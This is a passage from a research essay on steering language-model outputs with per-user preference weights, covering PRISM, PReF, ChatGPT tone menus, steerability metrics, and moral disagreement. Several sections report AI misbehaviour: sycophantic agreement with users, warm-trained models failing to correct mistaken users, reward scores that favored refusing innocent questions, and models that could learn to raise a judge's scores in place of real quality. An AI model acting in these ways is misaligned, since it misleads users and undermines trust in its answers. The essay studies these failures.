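*Beyond Preferences* (2026) found a similar gap by counting keywords. PRISM participants mentioned tone in 25.5% of their survey answers, but HelpSteer2's annotators mentioned it in only 3.6% of the reasons they gave for particular choices. For fairness, the figures were 11.5% and 0.7%. These were different people doing different tasks, which could account for some of the gap.

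### Stated importance and actual ratings

PRISM also allows a more direct test, because participants rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues used 29,347 of these ratings to estimate how much people rewarded measurable features of the text. Length, which the survey never asked about, mattered most. An answer one standard deviation longer than its competitors scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, other features being equal. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.9 points, and refusal language lowered it by 2.1.

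Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, even though people had rated safety at 80.5. They may still have been sincere about safety, since they didn't see answers with more of these phrases as safer.

How closely people's stated weights match their preferences depends heavily on how the attributes are measured. Chen and colleagues first measured each attribute with a text feature; for diversity, they counted phrases that introduce another viewpoint. People who rated an attribute as more important hardly rewarded its text feature any more than others did (0.09 points per standard deviation of stated importance, indistinguishable from zero). The figure rose to 0.93 when the team instead used other participants' impressions of each model. People who cared about creativity, for instance, favored the models that others found creative.

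Stated priorities are informative, but they refer to qualities as people perceive them. If a reward model's creativity score mostly tracks vocabulary, a user can sincerely state how much they value creativity and still get answers they didn't want.

People who had asked for brevity in other conversations, including earlier ones, favored longer answers less in their ratings. The relative importance they assigned to the seven attributes didn't predict how much they favored length. A concrete question such as "How long should answers be?" may therefore be more useful than asking people how much they value factuality, though Chen and colleagues haven't yet tested such questions.

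### Narrowing the weights with comparisons

Comparing answers asks less of people, since they only have to say which one they like better. Take answers A, B and C again, with scores of (9, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 9) for helpfulness and brevity, and let w be a person's unknown weight on helpfulness. Each choice rules out part of the range:

| Choice | What it implies | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | w is above 3/7 | 0.43 to 1 |
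| B over A | w is below 2/3 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| A over C | w is above 7/13 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

Three choices have cut the range to about an eighth of its original width, but this works only if every choice is reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose true weight is 0.6 would make all three of these choices only about 32% of the time. If they carelessly picked A over B, the program would permanently rule out every weight below 0.67, including their true one.

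A better method treats each choice as evidence instead of proof. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, look for the weights that maximize

Σ ln P(each recorded choice | w) − (β/2)(w₁² + … + wₖ²).

The first part favors weights that make the person's choices probable. The second penalizes large weights. The weights here can be positive or negative and needn't sum to one. Without the penalty, a few consistent choices would push the weights towards infinity, because larger weights make the same choices more probable.

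The method, PReF, also selects which two answers the person compares next, choosing the pair whose outcome it can predict least confidently from the choices so far. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in length, they give little information about the person's taste for formality, so PReF generates two answers that differ in formality. PReF did as well with 15 comparisons chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones.

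One method applies the weights to base functions, which are unnamed scores learned from many people's choices. GPT-4 later labelled some of them, for instance "Informal vs. Formal". A user can't easily inspect or correct a profile made of these weights. A person might also reject an answer because of a factual error and have the program record a dislike of formal language.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized version. The personalized version won 67% of the time (95% interval, 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially because the base functions came from simulated users. But nobody received answers tailored to another volunteer's weights, so some of the improvement might have come from changes that everyone would like.

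### Inferring weights from behavior

Inferring weights from ordinary use requires no effort from the person, but it provides little data. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that most methods produce a single set of weights for each user without indicating how reliable they are. Someone who picks a different style each time therefore gets weights as definite as those of someone who always picks the same one.

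One method converts each of a user's past choices into a bell curve, centered on the apparent preference and wider when that preference is less certain. It then combines the curves, with narrower ones counting for more. On a single scale, a choice pointing to 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another pointing to 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 combine to give 0.72. The method compares the result with a set of shared styles to work out the user's weights, so a new user benefits from what it has learned about others. It predicted people's choices better than earlier methods on three benchmarks, including PRISM.

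I'm less sure about its handling of mixed tastes.

The combined curve is always narrower than the curves it combines, even if they contradict each other. For example, choices pointing to 0.9 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, give 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07. A person who likes formal answers at work and casual ones at home could therefore get an estimate in the middle that looks more certain than one based on either choice alone. The method partly compensates by spreading such a person's weights over several styles and giving spread-out weights less influence in training, but this also treats a settled preference for a balance of styles as uncertainty.

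Chen and colleagues found that people differ in lasting ways. On a standardized scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23 across PRISM participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer, other things being equal. But those people are hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with weights from the other half.

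Information about each person did little to improve predictions of their choices. A single model for everybody put 65.8% of unseen pairs in the right order. Adding weights learned from each person's ratings changed this by −0.02 percentage points, their stated priorities by −0.23, and their written feedback by +0.13. Improving the shared model gained 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that fine-tuning on a person's own data was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's.

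These results are hard to reconcile with PReF's 67%, but the tasks were different. PRISM participants compared answers from 21 models from 2023, and some answers were probably worse regardless of the reader's taste. PReF chose comparisons that would bring out differences in taste, then used the weights to generate new answers. A few well-chosen questions may be more informative about a person's weights than a short history of ordinary use.

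### A user study of three interfaces

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let people try three ways of setting a preference. Their chatbots have no reward weights. They use activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text:

h ← h + d·v.

Here h is the model's internal state, v is a direction that separates, say, luxury recommendations from budget ones, and d is the strength of the user's preference. The study therefore provides evidence about interfaces, but little about how well a model trained on rewards would follow its settings.

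Fourteen people in the US and Canada took part, half of them daily users of language models. They chose a jewelry gift (budget or luxury), planned a trip to Paris (touristy or hipster), looked for date-night restaurants (Asian or American) and picked recipes (for kids or adults). They had already rated their own preferences on these scales. Everyone started with PROMPT, an ordinary chatbot without a setting, and then used the other three in random order, with a different task for each.

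| | SELECT | CALIBRATE | LEARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the setting | A slider from −100 to 100 | Two or three paired comparisons | The user's messages |
| Setting in the same direction as the stated preference | 86% | 86% | 57% |
| Average distance from the stated preference | 27.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| Participants who preferred it | 6 | 3 | 5 |

SELECT came closest to participants' earlier ratings, as expected when people set the number themselves, but some participants still moved the slider to the opposite side from their earlier rating. Many participants changed their minds during a task, so the earlier rating was not a fixed standard. Others doubted that the chatbot understood a label the same way they did.

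CALIBRATE asks a person to compare two answers, one at −100 on the scale and one at 100. If they slightly prefer the answer at 100, the other moves to the midpoint, 0. If they then slightly prefer the answer at 0, the one at 100 moves to 50, and stopping there gives a setting of 25, the new midpoint. A wrong first choice can rule out half the scale. One participant ended up at −75, a strong preference for budget gifts, and then kept asking for diamond studs and designer brands. Some people liked the procedure, and one compared it to an eye test, but others complained about the extra work and that they couldn't change the result.

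CALIBRATE's answers also had the highest correlation with people's stated preferences (0.59, against 0.46 for SELECT). However, they had almost no correlation with the calibrated settings themselves (0.04), so the comparisons probably don't explain the result. It may be due to people's follow-up messages or to chance in a small sample.

LEARN estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and which direction they want the setting to move, then adjusts it accordingly. It assigns a completely neutral message a third of the dissatisfaction it assigns a completely negative one, so a follow-up question that isn't a complaint can still shift the setting. Participants who liked LEARN found it natural to talk to. One participant who didn't like it felt judged when it inferred a preference she hadn't meant to express, and another ignored the percentages it displayed.

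On average, people rated SELECT about the same as PROMPT, and only CALIBRATE left them significantly more satisfied than PROMPT did. Bo and colleagues found a clear advantage over PROMPT when they used each person's favorite of the three, but the highest of three ratings tends to beat a single one. People differed in which one they preferred, and this is probably the more useful result because it suggests offering more than one way to set a preference. Each setting controlled only one contrast, so nobody had to weigh several attributes against each other.

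### Menus and defaults in ChatGPT

People can also state their weights by choosing from a menu, without using numbers. OpenAI added four settings of this kind to ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), and they had the same form a year later. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists them as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can set each to More, Default or Less, which gives 81 combinations. The page shows a sample answer for More and Less on each setting, which helps people see what the labels mean, but every sample answers the same question about job interviews.

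Users can combine these settings with one of seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says that the base style affects how ChatGPT communicates and not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. (Whether a warmer model stays equally accurate is a matter for the next section.)

OpenAI doesn't disclose any reward-weight mechanism behind the Characteristics settings. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the settings probably extend custom instructions, the standing requests that users can write for all their chats. A user can set all four to More, so the settings don't require trade-offs. None of them controls length, the feature on which PRISM participants differed most. The Efficient style gives concise answers, but it also makes the language plainer, so a user can't choose brevity on its own from these menus.

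A menu also affects only the people who use it. There appear to be no public figures on how many users change their Characteristics, and the nearest evidence concerns a different choice. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users had to select a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, if they wanted to use one. OpenAI then introduced a router that could select one automatically. The share of users who used reasoning models on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025). Willison took the figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu.

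Some of those people may have known about the menu and preferred quick answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that OpenAI gave that reason when it removed automatic routing for free users in December 2025. Even so, changing the default changed what many people used without their touching a setting. If weights work the same way, most people will get the default weights, and whoever chooses them will have more influence than one would expect in a system with sliders.

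## Whether responses follow the stated weights

Someone who moves a brevity slider wants answers to get shorter, by about the amount they had in mind, without becoming less accurate or polite. A model can get any one of these right and the others wrong, so researchers have to check separately whether an attribute changes, by how much, and which other attributes change with it.

Weights complicate the last two checks because they don't specify how much an attribute should change. In the three-answer example, a small cut in the helpfulness weight can leave A as the best answer, so a model that keeps returning A is following the weights correctly. A larger cut makes B the best answer, which scores two points lower on helpfulness and four points higher on brevity. The user's weights imply that this trade is worthwhile, so the loss of helpfulness isn't a side effect. A user asks for a definite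 amount of change only by giving a target score or describing the change, such as "slightly shorter".

### What the usual scores measure

The simplest measure is the slope of attribute scores against slider levels. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) sets sliders to levels from 1 to 7, has a judge score the attribute in each response, and fits a straight line to the scores. With a slope of 0.5, moving the slider up two levels raises the score by one point, and with a slope of zero the slider has no effect. Kendall's tau, which MOC's developers used, measures only whether the results fall in the right order. Neither measure shows what happened to the other attributes.

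The benchmark that Sorensen and colleagues sketch covers all the attributes at once. Its score is

Σ f(M_f), added up over every f in F,

where F is a set of ways to trade attributes off, such as weighted sums with different weights, and M_f is the model when it receives f. Following the weights scored 21.9 in the three-answer example, and always returning B scored 19.5. But the total also rewards plain quality. A stronger model that ignored the weights and gave everyone an answer at (8, 7) would score 7.8 + 7.5 + 7.2 = 22.5 and beat the model that follows them. To separate the two, one can give the model somebody else's weights and see how much the user loses. The first person's sum falls from 7.6 to 4.2 if the steerable model receives the third person's weights, while the stronger model's sum doesn't change at all.

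Hypervolume, the most common measure of a front, doesn't use the weights. The area of 55 that the answers A = (9, 2), B = (7, 6) and C = (3, 9) cover between them comes from adding up vertical strips:

| Helpfulness range | Highest brevity available | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 9 (from C) | 3 × 9 = 27 |
| 3 to 7 | 6 (from B) | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 7 to 9 | 2 (from A) | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Total | | 55 |

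A faulty model might swap its extreme answers, giving the one-liner to the person who wants helpfulness and the long answer to the person who wants brevity. Its hypervolume would still be 55 because it produces the same three points, but its benchmark sum would be only 4.2 + 6.5 + 3.4 = 14.1, far below that of a model that ignores the weights. Hypervolume can also be lower for a model that responds to the weights than for one that ignores them. A model that offers only A and C covers an area of 39, less than the 42 covered by a model that always gives B, although users of the first model would be better off on average.

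Because a model's front plots average scores, hypervolume also can't distinguish a model that writes in-between answers from one that alternates between extremes.

### A test of rewriting to order

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much models changed texts and with what side effects. They asked models to rewrite texts, and scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas calculate the scores, so an unreliable judge can't distort the results. Each text is a point in a four-dimensional space, and each request is an arrow from the original text to a goal.

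If z₀ is the original, z* the goal and ẑ the rewrite, the steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

- **Miscalibration** is the part of the error that lies along the arrow, divided by the length of the arrow.
- **Orthogonality**, their measure of side effects, is the part at right angles to the arrow, divided by the length of the change the model actually made.

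Suppose a user asks a model to rewrite a text with reading difficulty 0.2 and formality 0.3, raising difficulty to 0.6 and leaving formality unchanged. If the rewrite scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality, it falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The change in difficulty was roughly right, but the unrequested change in formality was larger.

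The main test used 64 texts from news articles, Reddit, novels and film synopses, with 32 goals for each. Every goal changed three attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. The prompts described these changes in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and the scoring allowed for their vagueness. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly over the space of possible goals because people often ask for longer, more formal text but rarely for shorter, more formal text, and a test built from chat logs would mostly miss the second kind of request.

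The tests covered GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini, and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at judging how much to change the text, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely decreased with size. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° between the requested change and the actual one. Even in that best case, the typical rewrite changed the text slightly more in unrequested directions than in the requested one.

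Much of the sideways movement followed a pattern. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when the requested changes in difficulty and formality went in the same direction, and 0.535 when they went in opposite directions.

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding specific instructions to the prompt and dropping the warning not to change anything else cut the 8B model's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe under every prompt. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts, the 8B model beat every model's single attempt, including GPT-4.1's, which suggests that it could already write better-matched responses but rarely did. This method takes a lot of computation for a small gain, since each doubling of the number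 of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

The third remedy was reinforcement learning with the steering error as a penalty. The test used an easier task with only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
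| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to get the amount right | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error corrected most of the miscalibration but did not reduce the side effects. However, the untrained model returned the text unchanged for 13% of the prompts, which causes no side effects. The model stopped doing this after training, so the comparison of side effects unfairly favors the untrained model.

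After training, side effects were also about equally large whether a request moved the two attributes together or apart, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to control them independently. I'm more cautious, because the gap closed almost entirely through the model getting worse at the easy requests, which move the attributes together. Orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for these requests and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that move the attributes apart.

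Another limitation is that the formulas measure reading difficulty only by the length of words and sentences, so a "side effect" may be a change that no reader would notice or mind. These models also received requests in words, without the training on weights that MAESTRO or MOC provides.

### Uneven steering, in older and newer models

Some settings also move more easily in one direction than the other. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put statements such as "It's important to treat other people with kindness and respect" into a model's system prompt as principles, then asked yes-or-no questions about the same trait. They tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits and views. Their index measures how far a model's answers moved, as a share of the full range between always and never showing the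 trait. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, and most of the other models showed the same imbalance.

This is partly because a model that already gives agreeable answers 80% of the time can move up by only 0.2 but down by 0.8, and many starting points in the benchmark were far from the middle. Llama 3 8B moved down by 0.56 on average, so it had at most about 0.44 of room to move up, and it used half of that. Whatever the cause, users who want more of a trait that the developer has already increased will find that the control has little effect.

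Small models have trouble producing exact amounts of even one attribute. *GenCtrl* (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for text with a given percentage of formality and told it the measured result after each attempt. Asked for 76.19%, it produced 64.04% and then corrected itself to 76.31%. Asked for 96.31%, it produced 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, so the feedback hardly changed the result. The model often copied whichever of its five example sentences was closest to the requested level. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found more generally that steering gets less reliable as the requested behavior becomes more specific.

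Measuring side effects also requires someone to decide how much weight each one gets. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) averages eleven side effects with equal weights, then redraws the weights a million times to check whether its comparison of steering methods depends on that choice.

The best evidence on current models comes from a test that scores two attributes separately. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, used a simulated user to pressure eight models over ten-turn conversations. One score measures sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users without good grounds), and the other measures whether the model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and situation. The researchers then changed only the system prompt. The table gives the share of conversations that failed on each attribute.

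| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, told to put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, told to put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The instruction sharply reduced sycophancy, the attribute it named, in all eight models, so current models can be steered. But coldness rose in all eight, significantly in five, including Claude Fable 5.1 (from 1.8% to 12.8%). About half of the new failures were severe, whereas nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

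With a third prompt, Pulipaka and colleagues asked for accuracy and for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. On the four models tested, this prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra, with no more cold responses than before. They tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The result still shows that most of the coldness was avoidable, though some trade-off remained because the accuracy-first prompt produced the least sycophancy.

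### Training a model to be warm

A side effect is most serious when it harms something the user never meant to trade away, such as accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training for warmth does this. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

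The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points.

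The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these standard tests could easily have concluded that the new tone was harmless.

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this check on only two models and stated its conclusion more strongly, using "undermines" where the published version uses "can undermine".

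Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed MOD, object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the errors may come from the training data and not from the warm tone. They argue that separating the two causes requires training a model on the same conversations without rewriting. They ran this comparison on three models of about 8 billion parameters, with about ten times as many conversations, and training on the unrewritten responses often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set of responses. They argue that casual multi-turn chats are a poor match for short factual questions, so training on them makes a model worse at those questions whatever the tone.

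This is a good objection, but it doesn't refute the original result. It can't easily explain why cold training on the same conversations left the larger models unharmed. Llama 8B was also the only model whose general knowledge suffered in the original study, so small models may be easier to damage. Some of Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that warmth is a cause. When they built a smaller training set that matched the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but a measure of honesty under pressure still fell in all three warm models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. All three did better on this measure when trained to vary their tone with the task. Both explanations are probably partly right, and running the unrewritten comparison on the larger models would help show how much each contributes.

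OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that a base style changes how the model communicates, not what it can do. The warmth study doesn't refute this, because it didn't test ChatGPT's menus, and training a model's parameters differs from picking a setting. If the Characteristics settings work by adding instructions, warm prompts are a closer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues tried warm system prompts on three models and found similar but smaller and less consistent accuracy losses, though Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama 8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to reason in steps.

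OpenAI's statement could be true and still mislead. The warm models could do nearly everything the originals could, but a person choosing "More" warmth would want to know that they were less likely to correct a sad user who was wrong.

### Why attributes move together

Some attributes necessarily conflict. For example, a one-line answer can't contain a full explanation. But the FIGS prompts and the best-of-four rewrites both show that models often change attributes together even when they could be changed separately.

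Correlated scores are one cause. Suppose that a developer keeps the best of sixteen responses by one score, which raises that score by about 1.8 standard deviations. If a second score has a correlation of ρ with the first and both follow bell curves, the second rises by about 1.8ρ, although nobody asked for it. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.9 standard deviations. Indifference to the second attribute therefore doesn't hold it still. With both scores on a standard scale, holding it still takes weights in the proportion

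(1, −ρ),

so a user who wants more helpfulness at the same length has to penalize length.

The correction also reduces the gain on the first attribute, multiplying it by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 when the correlation ρ is 0.5. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, so the factor is only 0.34 and the gain falls from 1.8 standard deviations to 0.6. Two attributes that raters rarely scored differently are hard to separate with almost any training method.

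The correlations come partly from human writing. Difficult texts tend to be formal. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model that learns to be kind may also learn to soften the truth. They also suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness. Miehling and colleagues cite related work in which models had more trouble adopting personas with statistically unlikely combinations of traits.

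Differences in scale between scores explain why moving a slider can have little effect at first and then a large one. An attribute's influence on a weighted sum depends on its weight multiplied by how much its score varies between the available responses. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness scores one of 0.5, equal weights give helpfulness four times the influence, and harmlessness needs a weight of 0.8, with helpfulness at 0.2, to match it. A user moving the harmlessness slider from 0.5 to 0.7 may see almost no change, and then a large one by 0.9. Developers can rescale the scores to have the same spread on average, but the spread also depends on the prompt. Nearly all answers to a question about cooking pasta are equally harmless, so the harmlessness slider should have no effect there.

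Finally, the reward model may be scoring something other than the attribute it is named for. MAESTRO's held-out scoring showed this for harmlessness, where the training scores had favored refusing innocent questions. Warmth has a similar problem. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked it with an automatic score based on whether GPT-2, an old language model, gives a text a higher probability after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues compared this score with people's judgments of which of two responses was more empathetic, it agreed with them only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Warmth and empathy aren't quite the same, and human raters did confirm that the models in the warmth study sounded warmer. But if a developer trained a "warmth" slider on that score, turning it up could produce responses that many users wouldn't consider warm. Pulipaka and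 colleagues released FIGS for testing only, because they expect that a model trained on their judge's scores would learn to raise those scores instead of becoming more honest or more considerate.

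## How much of moral and cultural disagreement weights can express

Most systems with adjustable weights offer attributes such as helpfulness, verbosity, humor and harmlessness. People disagree about how long an answer should be, but the deeper disagreements usually associated with plural values are about fairness, loyalty, faith or liberty, and changing the weight on verbosity doesn't express a view on any of these.

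Existing preference data contain little that developers could use to build scores for values such as justice. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the values in three datasets used for preference training and found mostly information-seeking and knowledge values. Justice and the rights of humans and animals made up 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT data, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4 and 1.76% of HH-RLHF. A developer who wanted a justice score would probably have to collect new ratings.

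New ratings could fill that gap, but whether weights would then express moral disagreement depends on what people disagree about. The best reason for optimism comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral intuitions rest on a few foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Spanning our differences*, an article on moral disagreement in medicine, summarizes his finding that opponents often differ in how much weight they give each foundation. According to *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives more strongly endorse the other three. If moral disagreement were only a difference in these weights, a preference vector with five numbers could express a good deal of political disagreement.

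### Telling a dying grandmother the truth

A hypothetical case shows which disagreements weights can express and which they can't. Ana and Ben are cousins whose grandmother is dying. The doctors have told the family but not her, and each cousin asks an assistant what to do. It can recommend telling her, or saying nothing unless she asks. Both cousins weight honesty at 0.6 and kindness at 0.4, but they would score the two recommendations differently on each attribute.

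| Scores by | Recommendation | Honesty | Kindness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tell her | 9 | 6 | **7.8** |
| Ana | Wait | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Ben | Tell her | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Ben | Wait | 7 | 8 | **7.4** |

Ana thinks it is deceitful to hide something her grandmother would want to know, and she expects her grandmother to value the chance to say goodbye. Ben thinks honesty forbids lying but allows silence, and he expects the news to spoil the grandmother's last good weeks.

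Suppose a third cousin, Carla, scores both recommendations as Ben does but gives honesty a weight of 0.8. Her sums are 7.6 for telling and 7.2 for waiting. She and Ben disagree only about how much each consideration matters, and weights can express that kind of disagreement.

Weights can't express the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because an ordinary system has a single reward model for everybody. If the model scores the way Ana does, telling scores higher than waiting on both honesty and kindness, and no positive weights will get Ben the advice he wants. He would have to put a negative weight on one of them, although he cares about both. If the model scores the way Ben does, Ana can get her answer by raising her weight on honesty above 0.75. But that would overstate how much honesty matters to her, and the assistant might then be blunter about her poetry than she wants.

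In a Chinese survey of 382 cancer patients and 482 families, 60.5% of patients would want to know if their illness were terminal, but only 34.4% of families would want the patient to know (reviewed in Hira, Palnati and Bhakta, 2025, *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*). The teachers interviewed for *Chinese medical teachers’ cultural attitudes influence palliative care education* explained the practice of withholding a prognosis by the duties to do good and avoid harm. Many people who favor telling patients also accept those duties.

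Part of the dispute is factual. In an Iranian study of 142 cancer patients that Hira and colleagues describe, those who knew their diagnosis reported worse physical, emotional and social functioning. By contrast, *Chinese medical teachers’ cultural attitudes influence palliative care education* cites research in which patients without a clear idea of their condition were more anxious. Neither correlation shows what telling a particular patient would do. But if Ben learned that his grandmother would cope well, he might change his mind without changing his weights.

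### Who defines fairness

Someone has to define how to score "fairness" before anyone can give it a weight, and that definition settles part of the disagreement in advance. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a response that scores high on fairness as one that shows "justice and equity", and a low-scoring response as one that shows cheating. Two people could both set fairness to the maximum and want opposite tax policies, because one takes equity to mean equal outcomes and the other takes it to mean rewards that match contributions.

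The moral labels that Adams and colleagues use also hide disagreement. The labels come from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of questions from Reddit with chatbot responses, each annotated by three crowd workers. When a worker links a response to a fairness rule, the response gets +1 for fairness if it agrees with the rule and −1 if it disagrees. It gets 0 if it is neutral or fairness doesn't come up. Adams and colleagues add the three scores, so a response that divides the workers (+1, −1 and 0) gets the same label as one that has nothing to do with fairness (three zeros).

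Defining an attribute more clearly removes only some of the disagreement about it. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were, and gave half of them a definition of extremely offensive language. Differences between regions were somewhat smaller with the definition but still significant. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Some of that 39.5% may only reflect how people use a rating scale, but a separate offensiveness score for each country would still leave most of the disagreement in place.

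The choice of raters still matters, because a developer who hires raters in one place is also choosing a mix of moral views. *D3CODE* (2024) grouped raters by their moral views and found that those who agreed most with every moral foundation came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, while those who agreed least came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the region around China.

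Using a language model as the rater leaves the interpretation of each value to the model. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026; a different group from PALM's) had several models rate the same texts from −10 to 10 on basic values such as benevolence and security. For 48% of the items, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having the models rank texts against each other cut this to 29% and brought the scores closer to human labels. Ranking works better, but models that agree can still share an interpretation that the user rejects.

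The obvious reply is to split the attribute. The questionnaire that Davani and colleagues used already scores equality and proportionality separately, so users could weigh these two ideas of fairness against each other. Users could also supply their own definitions. In the method that Adams and colleagues use, a definition is just a few lines of text in a prompt, so Ben could add that silence isn't dishonest. That would answer much of the objection, provided the model applies his definition correctly. It would also make the system harder to test, because a weight of 0.6 on honesty would no longer mean the same thing for every user.

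### Agreeing about harm, disagreeing about victims

Ben and Ana differ over what honesty requires. People can differ over harm in a similar way, and this may explain more political disagreement than differences in weight do. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies in which the two sides shared a concern for harm but made different assumptions about who is vulnerable to it. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than Haidt's foundations did.

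*Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (University at Buffalo School of Management, 2026) reports on studies with more than 6,000 participants in total. Liberals saw the environment and minorities as much more vulnerable than CEOs, the Bible or a church, while conservatives saw all of them as about equally vulnerable. So liberals and conservatives who put the same high weight on avoiding harm will still want different answers about policing or immigration.

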